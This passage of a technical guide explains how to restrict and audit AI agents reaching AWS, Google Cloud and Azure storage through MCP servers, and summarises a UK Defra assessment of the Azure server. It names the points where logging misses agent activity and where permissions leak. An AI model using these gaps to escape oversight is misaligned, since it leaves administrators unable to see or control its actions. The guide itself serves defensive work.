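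| Server | Setting to change | What happens if somebody forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, hosted | 1. Give the agent a role that can only list and read S3 data | The agent can delete whatever its identity can delete |
| | 2. Select that role when connecting, for example with `--profile` | The agent uses the developer's usual permissions, and the connection appears to work normally |
| | 3. Turn on data-event logging for S3 | The log shows bucket listings but not which files the agent read |
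| Google Cloud, storage | 1. Add the deny policy for tools not marked read-only | The agent can overwrite or delete files if the user can |
| | 2. Turn on Data Access logs for `mcp.googleapis.com` | No log entry shows that the request was a tool call |
| | 3. Turn on Data Access logs for Cloud Storage | The logs may not show which files the agent read |
| Azure, local | 1. Create an identity that can only read storage | The agent has the developer's permissions, possibly including full control |
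| | 2. Make the server use that identity | The server may use the developer's own sign-in instead |
| | 3. Turn on resource logs for each storage account | Nothing records which files the agent read |

Each vendor's setup has three settings, so who can undo them matters more than how many there are. All three Google settings are in the project, where a developer without administrator rights can't change them. AWS and Azure each depend on a choice made on the developer's machine. An AWS administrator can guard against a mistake there by also denying changes marked as coming through MCP.

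That deny rule may not be enough by itself, because the AWS server can create links for uploading files directly to S3, and AWS doesn't say in its tool guide whether those upload requests would still carry the mark. A role without write permission is safer, since a link can't grant more access than the identity that signed it has.

The proxy for the AWS server has a `--read-only` option, which AWS leaves off by default. It removes every tool not labeled as read-only. The removed tools probably include `call_aws`, which the agent needs to inspect buckets, so the option doesn't suit this goal. It also has no effect on clients that use browser sign-in, because they connect without the proxy (Ishikawa, 2026).

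To let an agent list buckets, Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Storage MCP server* recommends the Storage Admin role, which also allows the agent to create and delete them. The deny policy blocks the tools that would do this, but anyone who relies on the role alone lacks that protection. A custom role is a better starting point and needs only three storage permissions: `storage.buckets.list`, `storage.objects.list` and `storage.objects.get`.

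An administrator could replace the two Google log settings with one that covers all services. Google Cloud warns that these logs can be large and may cost extra, which is why they are off by default. For storage, the administrator should turn on both kinds of read logging, `ADMIN_READ` for listing buckets and `DATA_READ` for opening files.

Azure's three settings prevent changes but don't record every call. Neither the Activity Log nor the resource logs record lookups of the storage account itself. An agent inspecting storage would make these lookups often, because Microsoft's tool for them returns details such as whether the account allows public access. The local Azure server therefore can't meet this goal through settings alone.

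Microsoft's read-only setting would be a useful extra safeguard. It removes write-capable tools from the list in every mode, according to a copy of the server's command reference on Glama, another catalog of MCP servers. But it is one more setting on the developer's machine, so the restricted identity should come first.

### The UK environment department's assessment

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) has published *Analysis of Azure Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server for UK Government Adoption*. The paper is undated, but it mentions an event on 4 September 2025 and describes the server as a public preview, so Defra probably wrote it before the stable release on 28 October.

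Defra based its assessment on Microsoft's documentation, security companies' research and government standards, and doesn't report connecting the server to anything. The assessment covered more than the procedure above, including software licensing, where data is processed, network security and public records law.

When Defra checked the repository, it found that Microsoft had archived the original, `Azure/azure-mcp`, on 4 September and moved the project to `microsoft/mcp`. Defra warned that scripts still using the old repository could bring unpatched flaws into government systems, and told departments to use only the new repository or Microsoft's official packages.

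Defra also found that the server cannot give an agent less access than its user has. A civil servant signed in with full control of a live system would pass that control on to the agent. By default, the server offers all its tools, so someone who only wants to search logs also gets tools for creating virtual machines.

The department assessed the server against six of the cloud security principles set by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency. It rated the server compliant with four and partly compliant with the one on governance. It rated audit records "NOT MET by default". The local server writes its log to the developer's terminal window, and the log disappears when the window closes. Azure's own records might show that a person deleted something, but not that an agent had chosen what to delete.

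Defra recommended that a person approve every tool call, that each job have a restricted set of tools, and that a gateway copy every request and response to a central log. It considered the server suitable for experiments, sandboxes and non-critical development. It said live government systems would need extensive extra controls, and it ruled out the standard version for secret material.

The gateway would fill the gap in Azure's records, but it works only with a server that clients reach over a network. A local server exchanges messages with the client on the same machine, so the gateway has no network traffic to copy. A department that follows this advice would have to run the server remotely instead of locally.

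An Azure custom role can leave out a permission but can't forbid it. Defra's suggested role, which would let an agent restart virtual machines but explicitly deny deleting them, therefore needs correcting too. If the agent's identity has another role that allows deletion, the agent can still delete the machines.

Some of the assessment is now out of date. One objection was that the local server was only a preview, but it has since had a stable release, with more than 170 tools (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also added confirmation prompts for secrets. But the download page for version 2.0.2 still labels the remote version, which the gateway requires, as a preview. In March 2026, the server also still offered every service and allowed writing by default.

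Defra imagined policy advisers and financial analysts using the server to look up costs. Microsoft says the local server is "strictly for developer use", so that plan would need the remote version too. A similar assessment should give its date and the server's version at the top, so that readers can tell which findings to check again.

### When not to connect

If the company must have a record of every call, it shouldn't connect the local Azure server to its storage. It also shouldn't connect any integration if the administrator can't confirm who published it, or if it still works after the administrator has revoked access and waited for the change to take effect.

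A company that keeps test and live data under the same permissions should separate them before connecting an integration. Otherwise, even a test of a harmless change runs with access to real customer records, and a mistake could be permanent.

It may also be better not to connect the integration if the agent would read both private data and files from outsiders, and another connected server can send information out. If the developers need that other server, the agent should have access only to buckets without private data.

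Some jobs don't need a connection. For a one-time review of unused buckets, the developer could run a command that lists the buckets with their dates and paste the output into the chat. The agent can suggest which ones look abandoned, and the developer can check and delete them by hand. This takes a few more minutes but gives the agent no access to the account. It makes less sense for a weekly review or for thousands of buckets, where setting up a restricted role is worth the effort.

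### What to recheck after an update

An assessment can go out of date within months. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed seven tools for its storage MCP server, none of them for deleting anything. By August, the list had nine, including `delete_bucket` and `delete_object`. Google's MCP server release notes through late July don't mention the new tools, though Google may have announced them elsewhere.

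Google Cloud labels `delete_object` as destructive and not read-only, so the deny policy blocks it.

The May list also included `write_text`, which could destroy data by replacing a file's existing contents. A reviewer who searched only for "delete" would have missed it.

Anyone can request Google's tool list without signing in, so a simple script could compare it with the saved copy every day. This check would be much less useful for AWS, because `call_aws` keeps the same name on the list while the operations it can run change. AWS says it will support new operations within days of their launch, which is another reason to use a role that allows only a few named read actions.

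Changes to how permissions work are harder to spot. For example, AWS stopped checking the permissions that some customers had used to block agents. The best check is to repeat the refused write every month, even if the vendor hasn't announced any changes. This takes a few minutes and also shows whether the attempt still appears in the logs.

New features can weaken a restriction too. On 5 June 2026, AWS began letting agents switch between accounts and roles for each command (AWS, 2026). The agent can use only the profiles that the developer listed when starting the connection, but if the developer adds a profile with write access, the agent can choose it without asking. AWS suggests making a read-only profile the default and having the client require approval for riskier profiles. An administrator should look for added profiles when rechecking the configuration.

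Other updates give administrators better controls. Since 2 July, Google Cloud has let them write rules for individual tools, so a company that had blocked a whole server because of one tool can now block only that tool.

The company can replace `@latest` with a version number in the local Azure server's setup command and repeat the tests before each upgrade. At the same time, it's worth checking whether the repository has been archived, because an archived project won't get any more fixes.
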